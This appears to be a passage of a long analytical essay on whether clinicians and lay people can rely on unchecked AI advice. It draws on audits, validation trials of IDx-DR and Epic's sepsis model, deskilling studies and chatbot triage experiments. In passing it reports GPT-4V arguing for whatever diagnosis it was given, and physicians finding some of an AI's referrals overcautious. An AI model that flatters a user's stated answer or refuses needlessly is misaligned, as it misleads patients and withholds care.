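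A specialist who suspects this problem can ask for the records of every patient with both infections, and three or four records might be enough to reveal it. Targeted audits are much better than random ones at finding rare errors that someone has thought of, but a random sample gives the specialist some chance of finding unexpected ones.

Utah relied on expert judgment about how each of its riskiest drugs could cause harm. In a memorandum, it proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat that can cause dangerous heart rhythms, especially in people who have had a heart attack. For three drugs that prevent clots, it proposed that the AI ask about bleeding, stroke symptoms, new painkillers and planned procedures, and refer the patient to a physician after any "yes". It also proposed regular physician visits and up-to-date laboratory results. The state's presentation to the medical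 board lists one drug as removed, presumably flecainide.

This was sensible, because counting errors would have taken too long. Showing that fatal errors occur in fewer than one renewal in 10,000 would take about 30,000 reviews with no fatal error, and physicians would have to notice every such error. The state can also watch for harm directly. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had not been told of any serious safety incident by Doctronic or the public. This is weak evidence, because the pilot had so few patients and a patient harmed by a renewal may blame the illness instead.

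### When the program changes

An audit covers only the version of the program that produced the audited cases. Doctronic's agreement provides for continuous improvement of the AI, but its phases are based on the number of patients, and nothing in them requires the count to restart after an update. According to TechTarget, the Stanford researcher Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after its adoption and the changes get less scrutiny than the original tool did.

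Even a well-meant change can lead a program to make decisions that its audit didn't cover. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests, since physicians had found some of its referrals overcautious. The system referred 28% of requests, and physicians judged 31% of those referrals overcautious, which is about 9% of all requests. If the AI began approving all of these, they would make up about one in nine renewals, and the earlier audit of its recommended renewals would have included none like them. Physicians did review these cases, but the AI would have to distinguish them from the justified referrals.

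Frequent updates also stop audit results from accumulating. With the 20,000 renewals a year assumed above and a 10% sample, a year of clean reviews gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the error rate if the program stays the same. If the program changes every month, each version gets only about 167 reviews, and the bound is 1.8% even if they are all clean. An update that tripled the error rate from 0.5% to 1.5% would raise the expected number of errors in a month's sample from 0.8 to 2.5, an increase that could easily be mistaken for chance.

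A company can save much of this effort by running the new version on cases that physicians have already reviewed. If an update changes the decision in 3% of 1,250 old cases, physicians need to review only about 38, because their earlier verdicts still apply to the rest. But Doctronic's AI also decides what to ask, and an old conversation doesn't contain a patient's answer to a new question, so physicians would still need to review a new random sample after each major update.

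## When is it reasonable to follow advice that nobody checks?

A nurse who can't judge a program's advice can't judge an auditor's work either, so even a clinic with regular audits has to trust someone. Plato raises the same problem in *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), where Socrates asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from a pretender. They would have to check whether what the doctor says about health and disease is true and whether the treatment is right, which only someone who knows medicine can do. Socrates concludes that people can recognise competence only in their own craft. This is a serious loss, because people who could recognise it in every craft would hand each matter to someone who understood it.

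### What a novice has to go on

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and has no time to become an expert. Five things might help the novice choose: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records. Most of these are less useful when the adviser is a machine, but a track record can be more useful.

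A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn from watching experts debate, because one who answers every objection probably knows more than one who doesn't. But quick, smooth replies are weak evidence of expertise, since a well-coached witness can give them too, and an LLM can give them on either side of almost any question. In Xu and colleagues' experiment on skin diagnosis, GPT-4V argued for whichever diagnosis it was given, right or wrong.

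As with second readers, agreement helps only if the advisers are at least partly independent. Suppose a mole is as likely to be dangerous as not, and an adviser who is right 80% of the time calls it dangerous. The probability that it is dangerous is now 80%. If an equally accurate, fully independent adviser agrees, the probability rises to 94%. It stays at 80% if the second adviser merely repeats the first, and reaches 86% if the second repeats the first half the time and otherwise judges independently. Agreement between two LLMs that learned from much the same text could leave the probability anywhere in this range. In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes Goldman's principle that a dependent opinion adds nothing, but a user who asks three chatbots still can't tell how much the second and third answers add.

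A medical degree is good evidence of a person's competence partly because people who can pass the examinations can usually also do simpler medical tasks. That inference is riskier for a program, which may do very well on an examination and still fail at something most nurses can do. Financial interests matter too, because a program's maker has income to protect even though the program does not. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

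Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Few people can predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there that day can check the prediction. This also partly answers Plato, because people without medical knowledge can see that patients who receive a treatment recover faster than patients who don't, even when choosing the treatment requires that knowledge.

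A track record is much easier to build for a machine than for a person. A company can run a program on 10,000 test cases, more than anyone can ask a physician to diagnose, and the results still apply later if the company doesn't change the program. Nobody can be sure that a physician will judge the same way next year.

### When buyers never find out

People often can't find out whether the advice they followed was right. A driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair doesn't know whether a cheaper one would have been enough. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni called such services credence goods, which are goods whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. Much medical and legal advice is like this. Buyers have little reason to pay more for quality they can't see, so a company that spends money on making its advice more accurate may never earn it back.

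Liability can give a company a financial reason to reduce errors. Suppose a medical program handles 10,000 cases a year and gets 100 of them wrong, and each mistake does $20,000 worth of harm. If the company has to pay for the harm, halving the errors saves it $1 million a year. But if only a tenth of the injured patients realise what happened and win compensation, the saving shrinks to $100,000. Liability can also distort advice, because a company that pays for missed diseases but not for needless referrals has a reason to refer too many patients.

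In *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter used a laboratory experiment with 936 participants to test markets in which sellers know better than buyers what the buyers need. Liability made these markets work much better. Letting buyers verify which service they had received made at most a small difference, and competition lowered prices without making the markets more efficient. However, the experiment made it impossible for liable sellers to provide too little treatment, which is a stricter rule than any real court can enforce.

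### A program that diagnoses on its own

Testing a program on many cases with known answers, called system validation, gives it a formal track record. One of the best examples is IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and within seconds the program reports that it has found more than mild disease, that it hasn't, or that the images aren't good enough. No doctor looks at the images. In 2018 IDx-DR became the first program in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to diagnose on its own.

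For the trial behind that decision, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took stereoscopic pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina, and three experienced readers graded these without knowing what the program had reported. The results for the 852 patients with a reference grade were:

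| | Program found disease | Program found none | Images not good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present (208 patients) | 173 | 25 | 10 |
| Disease absent (644 patients) | 65 | 556 | 23 |

Among patients who got a result, the program detected 87% of those with the disease (its sensitivity). It cleared 91% of healthy patients (its specificity), after an adjustment for the researchers' deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients. Ten patients with the disease had poor images. If the clinic sends them to a specialist, 88% of all patients with the disease are caught. If it does not follow up, the figure is 83%. Another 40 patients had no reference grade. If the program was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity was 80.7%.

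IDx, the company that made the program, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was one of its directors and shareholders. But the researchers set their targets in advance after discussing them with the FDA, and an outside firm locked the program and kept the results from the company until the end.

A clinic without an eye specialist can reasonably follow this program's advice without checking it. The trial took place in similar clinics with similar staff. About 4% of the patients whom the program cleared had the disease, but it missed only one of the 38 whose photographs showed a threat to their sight, and guidelines recommend yearly examinations anyway. The alternative, an examination by an eye doctor, also misses disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which eye doctors who examined patients directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of such disease, and fewer than half of people with diabetes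 have the recommended examinations.

The record covers only one disease, though. Eleven patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the program cleared six of them. It did not test for glaucoma, but a patient who hears that the program found nothing may think their eyes are healthy.

IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, advertises its renamed program on its *LumineticsCore* page as needing no specialist to review the results. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the company reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it. The company also says it accepts liability for the performance of its algorithms, a policy the same review calls exceptional. This gives it a reason to care about errors that its customers can't see. It now has competition from a program that works with a handheld camera and gave more than 99% of patients a result in its trials, according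 to Retinal Physician's *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening*.

Later studies of IDx-DR have produced less clear-cut results. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports a Dutch test in which IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, 7.8% of patients could not get a result because images were missing.

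### A record that did not hold up

Epic, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of American hospitals and health systems, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Physicians and nurses could ignore its alerts, but they had no good way of knowing whether a patient without an alert was safe.

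In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured the area under the curve, the probability that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

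Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic relied on billing codes, while the researchers used clinical signs. The model also counted antibiotics as a warning sign. If a physician suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, and the score then rises, the model seems to have predicted the illness, but the physician learns nothing new. This is Goldman's problem of dependent advisers, because the score partly reflected the physician's own opinion.

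How well the model worked also depended on the patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that it scored 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems and beat the old version at all of them. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or get far too many alerts. Even at these thresholds, only 13 to 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis.

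The 60% also leaves out patients who became septic in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model warned of only about 42% of all cases there. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

The same seems true of Epic's other tools. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that they generally performed worse, and less consistently, in independent tests than in the company's own.

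### New patients and new habits

A program can do worse in a new place even if nobody has changed it. An almost identical version of IDx-DR found 97% of diseased patients in a laboratory dataset, ten points more than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues think the results differed because the laboratory cases were more highly selected, newly trained staff took poorer photographs, and the reference readers in the clinic trial could see more of the retina.

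A positive result is also less likely to be right where the disease is rarer. In the trial, about a quarter of patients had the disease, and 73% of positive results were right. In a clinic where 5% have it, only 33% would be right with the same sensitivity and specificity, so about two of every three patients the program referred would not have the disease.

Changes in practice are harder to notice. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt a physician to order both, and so help create the evidence that it was right. The researchers found no rise in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, so the effect was probably small. Still, a track record becomes outdated as patients and habits change, which is one reason to continue audits.

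### Letting the program decline a case

A program doesn't have to answer every case. IDx-DR abstains when it can't read the images, and other programs can abstain when their confidence is low. Suppose a program is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. It reports high confidence on 800 of the 1,000 and is right on 96% of those, but on only 66% of the other 200. If it abstains on those 200, the advice it still gives is right 96% of the time instead of 90%.

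| Who decides the 200 uncertain cases | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The program | 900 |
| A specialist who is right on 88% of them | 944 |
| A specialist who is right on 70%, because they are hard | 908 |
| A novice who is right on 50% | 868 |

Abstaining helps only if whoever takes over does better than the program on the cases it declines. The program's 90% average is irrelevant to whether it should abstain. If the specialist finds the same cases hard, 200 consultations produce only eight more right answers. In a clinic with no specialist, the nurse may do better with the program's uncertain answer than with none.

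The program is also wrong on 32 cases where it reports high confidence. The HIV recommendation would probably be one of them, because it follows a rule that is right for most patients. A confidence threshold won't catch such a mistake, but the maker could also have the program withhold advice for any type of patient missing from its validation study, such as people with a fungal infection of the brain.

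When an AI sometimes abstains from giving advice, people may treat the advice they do get differently. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight financial decisions with an AI's help. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone to switch to a different good option. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53.3% of those who had seen the AI abstain took this advice, compared with 38.2% of those who had not. Among everyone else, 68.1% of those who had seen it abstain took the advice, compared with 73.4% of those who had not, a drop that could be due to chance.

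If that drop is real, abstention slightly discourages the people who most need good advice. But the experiment can't show whether abstention helps anyone tell good advice from bad, because all the advice was correct and the AI abstained at random. The comparison was also uneven, because where one group got no advice, the other was told to pick the alternative good option, even if their own choice was already fine. Some of the self-rated experts may have become less receptive because the AI had second-guessed them for no reason.

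### When experts make the advice worse

The paradox seems to call for more expert checking. The strongest objection is that once a program outperforms the experts, their corrections may do more harm than good. With the symbols from the formula for joint accuracy, an expert's overrides help only when

(1 − a)du > af(1 − u)

The left side is the share of cases in which the expert rejects wrong advice and gets the answer right. The right side is the share in which the expert rejects correct advice and gets the answer wrong.

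Suppose a specialist is right 88% of the time alone and, like the raters of the teaching videos, rejects 44% of wrong advice and 10% of correct advice. This specialist's overrides would raise one program's accuracy from 90% to 92.8% but lower a better program's from 99% to 98.2%. The overrides stop helping once the program is right about 97% of the time, or about 95% if the specialist can solve only half of the cases the program gets wrong.

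Experiments had already shown this pattern with older systems. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 such experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat the better one when that was the human, and to do worse when it was the AI.

AI now has a large lead over physicians on some tests of diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

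If those figures for the hard cases held in practice, a generalist's overrides would help only if the generalist rejected wrong diagnoses nearly nine times as often as correct ones. For the raters of the teaching videos, the ratio was 4.4. But IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that specialists or teams usually handle such cases, and none took part in the comparison. A specialist who could solve 80% of them alone would need a ratio of only 1.2. The objection is therefore strong against routine overrides by generalists but much weaker against overrides by the right specialist.

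The objection also doesn't resolve the paradox, because the generalist would then be in the same position as the nurse. MAI-DxO was wrong on 17% of the hard cases, and a physician who could solve only about a third of those cases would often be unable to tell which of its answers were wrong.

A program that outperforms experts is also harder to validate. If researchers treat the experts' opinions as the right answers, they will count the program as wrong whenever it detects something the experts missed. They need a better standard, such as the wider photographs in the IDx-DR trial, a biopsy, or what later happens to the patient.

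Simulated cases leave much of a physician's work untested. A published case contains findings that somebody thought to look for and write down, while a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly. The journal's cases all have a diagnosis worth publishing, so they can't show how often the system would order invasive tests for people with nothing serious. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has announced a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital. If the researchers record the system's diagnosis, the physician's own diagnosis before seeing it, and the physician's final decision, they could find out whether it helps when physicians override the system.

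## Does relying on advice wear away the knowledge needed to check it?

The calculations so far assume that a person's knowledge stays fixed, so an expert who catches 95% of wrong advice today will still catch 95% after years of using the program. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave reasons to doubt this. Her examples were industrial plants where a computer controls the process and a human operator takes over if something fails. Operators who no longer run the plant by hand become less skilled at it and find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. Yet taking over requires more skill than running the plant normally, because something has already gone wrong. The first automated plants could rely on operators who had once run them by hand, but later operators would not have had that practice.

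Relying on advice can weaken people's checking of it in three ways. Experienced people can lose their skills. Trainees can fail to gain them, which *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) calls "upskilling inhibition". People who still have the skills can stop paying attention when errors become rare. More practice could restore a lost skill, but it wouldn't necessarily keep anyone alert.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

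The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After introducing the AI, the centres used it or not depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

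The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one fell by 31%.

The decline may have had little to do with skill, though. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload might be responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on inspection times.

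Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either they had lost enough skill to cancel out the AI's help, or something else, such as workload or patient mix, had lowered detection with or without the AI. Three months is also a short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, which is closer to inattention than to lost knowledge.

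In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
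| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

(The Polish figures are for patients with an adenoma, and the Norwegian ones for patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm. In Poland, the last two columns cover the same three months.)

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the AI. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything from a 24% drop to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. That range includes a modest loss, but not one as large as the Polish estimate. However, these doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

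Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish decline could be a temporary effect that occurs while doctors are using AI for other patients. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), counts against this. Doctors at one centre worked both with and without AI for three years, and their detection without it did not decline. Its researchers warn in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the studies differ too much for firm conclusions. Sánchez likewise concludes that the reviewed evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting any loss of skill is.

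*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a better test: give teams a tool in random order, then compare how well they perform without it after having had it for different lengths of time. This would separate the tool's effect from the effects of events that touch every team, such as the suspension of a screening programme.

### Skills that trainees never learn

One small study suggests that training with AI can make doctors better even when they later work without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor did without AI after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained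 doctors also seem to have spent about a minute longer looking, perhaps because they had learned to be thorough from the AI's frequent alerts. But with only three doctors in each group, the difference in detection may come from the individual doctors rather than their training.

The less experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after the period with AI as before it, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But about 17 months had passed by then, and ordinary practice might have improved their skills. Without a similar group that never had AI, nobody can tell whether these doctors learned less than they would have without it.

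Experiments outside medicine allow that comparison, though mostly over minutes or weeks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports one in which 354 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant. When the researchers removed the assistant without warning, the people who had used it did worse on the next three problems and gave up more readily than those who had never had it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a high-school mathematics experiment in which students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse alone than students who had no AI. A version of the chatbot designed to guide students largely avoided this harm.

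Not every experiment found harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that some of the benefit of AI remained after people lost access to it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two studies with opposite results. Software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz, but in an experiment with 211 people, AI access raised later unaided test scores. In both studies, people seemed to learn more when they engaged with the AI's explanations than when they had it do the work. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn to begin with.

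When a trainee works with AI, a supervisor may not notice what the trainee hasn't learned. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people did better on logic puzzles with AI than they did later without it. An editorial quoted in Calafiore's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (2026) warns that AI could hide a colonoscopy trainee's weaknesses until somebody turns it off.

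### Can checking teach people to stop checking?

Even skilled people find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Bainbridge cites research showing that highly motivated people can't do it effectively for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators write down instrument readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, if a clinic makes nurses tick a box marked "I have checked this recommendation", they could tick it without checking.

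Rowe (2026), in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, argues that telling people to check everything an AI says can make them trust it more. Teachers hope that students who check an AI's answers will find mistakes and become sceptical, but as AI improves, the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones that students can't detect. A student who checks carefully and finds nothing wrong concludes that the AI is reliable and that checking is a waste of effort.

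Suppose a program gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and a nurse catches 50 of the errors. The nurse sees an error rate of 5%, half the true rate. A better program gets only 10 cases wrong, but these errors are subtle and the nurse catches one. The nurse sees an error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. Rowe is right that the nurse's confidence would become more exaggerated. Still, the nurse should trust the better program more, because 9 errors get past the nurse instead of 50.

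Rowe offers an argument without data. Trattner's *Verification Learning Theory*, from October 2026, turns a similar idea into a mathematical model. It covers training in which people see an AI's verdict on whether evidence supports a claim, make their own judgment, and then read a correct explanation from another source. For example, an AI might say that a trial in trained athletes can't show whether a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise. A learner can copy that verdict or check whether the trial studied the right people. The theory predicts that learners improve mainly through the checks they make themselves.

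In the model, people update their belief about the AI's reliability by averaging what they were told with what they have seen. If someone hears that the AI is right 80% of the time and gives this as much weight as 10 verdicts, then after 30 correct verdicts they will believe it is right (10 × 0.8 + 30)/40 = 95% of the time, and so they check less. This is much like Rowe's argument, except that Trattner's learners find out about every error, while Rowe's students would count the errors they missed as correct answers.

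Trattner simulated how well people would judge new claims without AI 90 days after training:

| Training | Claims people checked | Gain in later accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI is always right, and people know it | 16% | (baseline) |
| AI is always right, but people hear that it sometimes errs | 40% | +2.4 points |
| AI sometimes errs, and people know it | 57% | +3.6 points |
| AI is always right, but the task can't be done without checking | 100% | +5.8 points |

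According to Rowe, checks that find nothing wrong discourage the habit of checking, but in Trattner's model they still build skill at checking, provided a correct explanation follows. Both could be true, in which case a student would become better at checking but less inclined to do it.

Experiments support some parts of the theory. People rely more on machines they believe to be reliable, and people who have experienced a machine's failures check it more than people who have only heard about them. But nobody has tested the theory's main claims, that a warning alone improves later judgment and that people learn equally well from a check whatever prompted it. The simulated gains follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence for them. The theory also doesn't cover everyday work without feedback, or the loss of skills people already have, so it doesn't apply to the Polish doctors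 or the nurse.

### Ways to keep the skill

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. The colonoscopy studies give mixed support for this. The Polish doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, so if they did lose skill, this unaided practice didn't prevent it. The Japanese doctors also did many without AI and showed no decline, but the study had no comparison group that always used AI.

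Unaided practice can also be worse for patients. Calafiore reports a study of 334,000 colonoscopies in which adenoma detection rose by 4.2 percentage points at American veterans' hospitals that received AI and fell by 0.7 points at those that didn't. If that difference of about 5 points is typical, a doctor who does 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI will find adenomas in about five fewer patients. Practising on simulators or on old images with known outcomes avoids this risk, but Bainbridge points out that simulators can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of.

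People who have to commit to an answer before they see the AI's are less likely to follow the AI when it is wrong, but they may not learn much. Trattner describes experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people judged the nutrients in meals. Those who answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. People learned when the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation, or when they answered first and then read a correct explanation. Committing first also takes time, and if people then stick to their own answers, they benefit less from a program that is more accurate than they are.

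Showing people the machine's errors during their training can make them check its advice more, but novices may gain little unless someone explains the errors. A nurse who learns only that the HIV recommendation was wrong might become suspicious of every recommendation, while one who also learns the rule about cryptococcal meningitis can recognise the next such case. People can retain simple rules like this. Trattner cites studies in which people who learned rules for judging claims about treatments, from school lessons or a podcast, still did better a year later.

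The main risk is that people who see a program fail may stop using it even when it is better than they are. For this reason, Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a working system fail more often. A hospital can instead keep the errors in separate training sessions. When it plants errors to measure its auditors, it could also explain those errors once the auditors have answered, so that the same cases serve as training.

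### Which skills are worth keeping?

Some skills may not be worth this effort. Charlotte Blease, who studies AI in medicine, says in a post on the health forum HIFA that some deskilling is inevitable and "not necessarily a bad thing". The formula for joint accuracy supports this when the program is very accurate. If a program is right 99% of the time, even the expert from the first example raises accuracy only to 99.5%. Maintaining the skills of thousands of clinicians for that half a percentage point might not be worthwhile, unless errors are very harmful or the program often stops working.

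But the arrangements for checking advice depend on some people keeping their skills. A second reader helps most when the first can form an independent opinion. When a program abstains, a specialist must be able to handle the case, and these cases are often the hardest. Researchers who validate a program need people who can establish the right answers without it. Audits lose much of their value if the auditors lose their skill, because finding no errors in a sample is weaker evidence when the auditors are more likely to miss them.

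Even a clinic that follows a program's advice without checking it needs staff who can examine a patient. If a nurse doesn't notice the stiff neck and confusion that suggest meningitis, nobody will enter them, and neither the program nor a later auditor can take them into account.

Auditing and validation need far fewer experts than checking every case, so a health system could let many clinicians lose a skill while a smaller group kept it. But specialists usually learn on easy cases before hard ones, and programs are likely to take over the easy cases first. The health system would therefore have to set aside some easy cases for trainees, even if the program would handle them better. Auditors who use the same program in their daily work would also need regular practice without it.

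## What changes when the adviser is a general AI assistant?

A health system can decide which experts keep their skills and which cases they audit. Nobody does either for a person at home who asks an AI assistant about a rash and then about an eviction notice. The retinopathy program IDx-DR answers a single question about one disease, so a trial with 900 patients could measure how often it was right. A general assistant answers almost any question from almost anyone, and people often act on its answers before any professional has seen them.

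An assistant therefore has no single accuracy for a user to rely on. Suppose one answers 800 questions about common illnesses and 200 about local housing law, and gets 90% of the medical questions right but only 40% of the housing questions. A tenant who would get half of the housing questions right alone would do better without the assistant, even though it is right 80% of the time overall. The tenant can't tell this from the wording, because the assistant writes equally fluently about both subjects.

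*ALLMTS* (2026) shows how much written guidelines can help an LLM with a fixed task. The task is telephone triage, in which a nurse reads a brief note and decides whether a caller needs an ambulance, an emergency department, an appointment or care at home. An LLM that made this decision directly was right 47% of the time. Accuracy rose to 95% when an LLM instead picked the relevant guideline from the set that nurses use and answered its questions in order, with the first "yes" determining the recommendation. (The comparison may overstate the improvement if the reference answers came from the same guidelines.) An auditor can also check which guideline the system picked and which question it answered "yes". But nobody has written such guidelines for everything people ask an assistant.

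Even when an assistant's accuracy has been measured, the result may not hold for long, because companies change their models often. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), an article on legal AI, notes that performance is often unstable within a single named version.

### Good models, poor results

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave each of 1,298 British adults one or two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the reader were the patient. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led them to that choice. Before answering, three groups talked to an LLM, and a fourth used whatever source they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

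The models did very well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the whole scenario, but people using the same models did badly:

| Named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

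The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the group without an LLM, which implies that this group named one just under half the time. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. Participants did so 43% of the time, compared with 56% for the models alone and 20% for random guessing.

The fall from about 95% to 69% happened before participants had a right answer to accept or reject. The main cause seems to have been missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message left out something the model needed, and in nine of those the participant never added any more symptoms. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them. MYCIN also prompted its users for each fact its rules required, but chatbot users mostly decide for themselves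 what to mention.

The further fall from 69% to under 34.5% is closer to the paradox. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. If all their answers came from those suggestions, they were about 1.2 times as likely to keep a correct one as a wrong one. The figure for the raters of the teaching videos was 1.6.

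Some participants may have recognised the right condition but not listed it because they had already decided what to do. A few found ways to test the advice. One held back a symptom and later used it to check the conditions the model had suggested. A different participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, and neither could see the other's advice.

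Lay people did gain from AI in Xu and colleagues' experiment with skin moles, where the AI had the whole image, so nobody had to describe the mole.

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and current models are much better. That may not fix either problem, since the 2024 models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the facts. Most newer tests also leave out the user. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, underestimated some emergencies and recommended unnecessary care for some minor problems. Clinicians had written the cases for that test, and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that scores on such well-organised cases can't show how a model handles a patient's first, muddled description.

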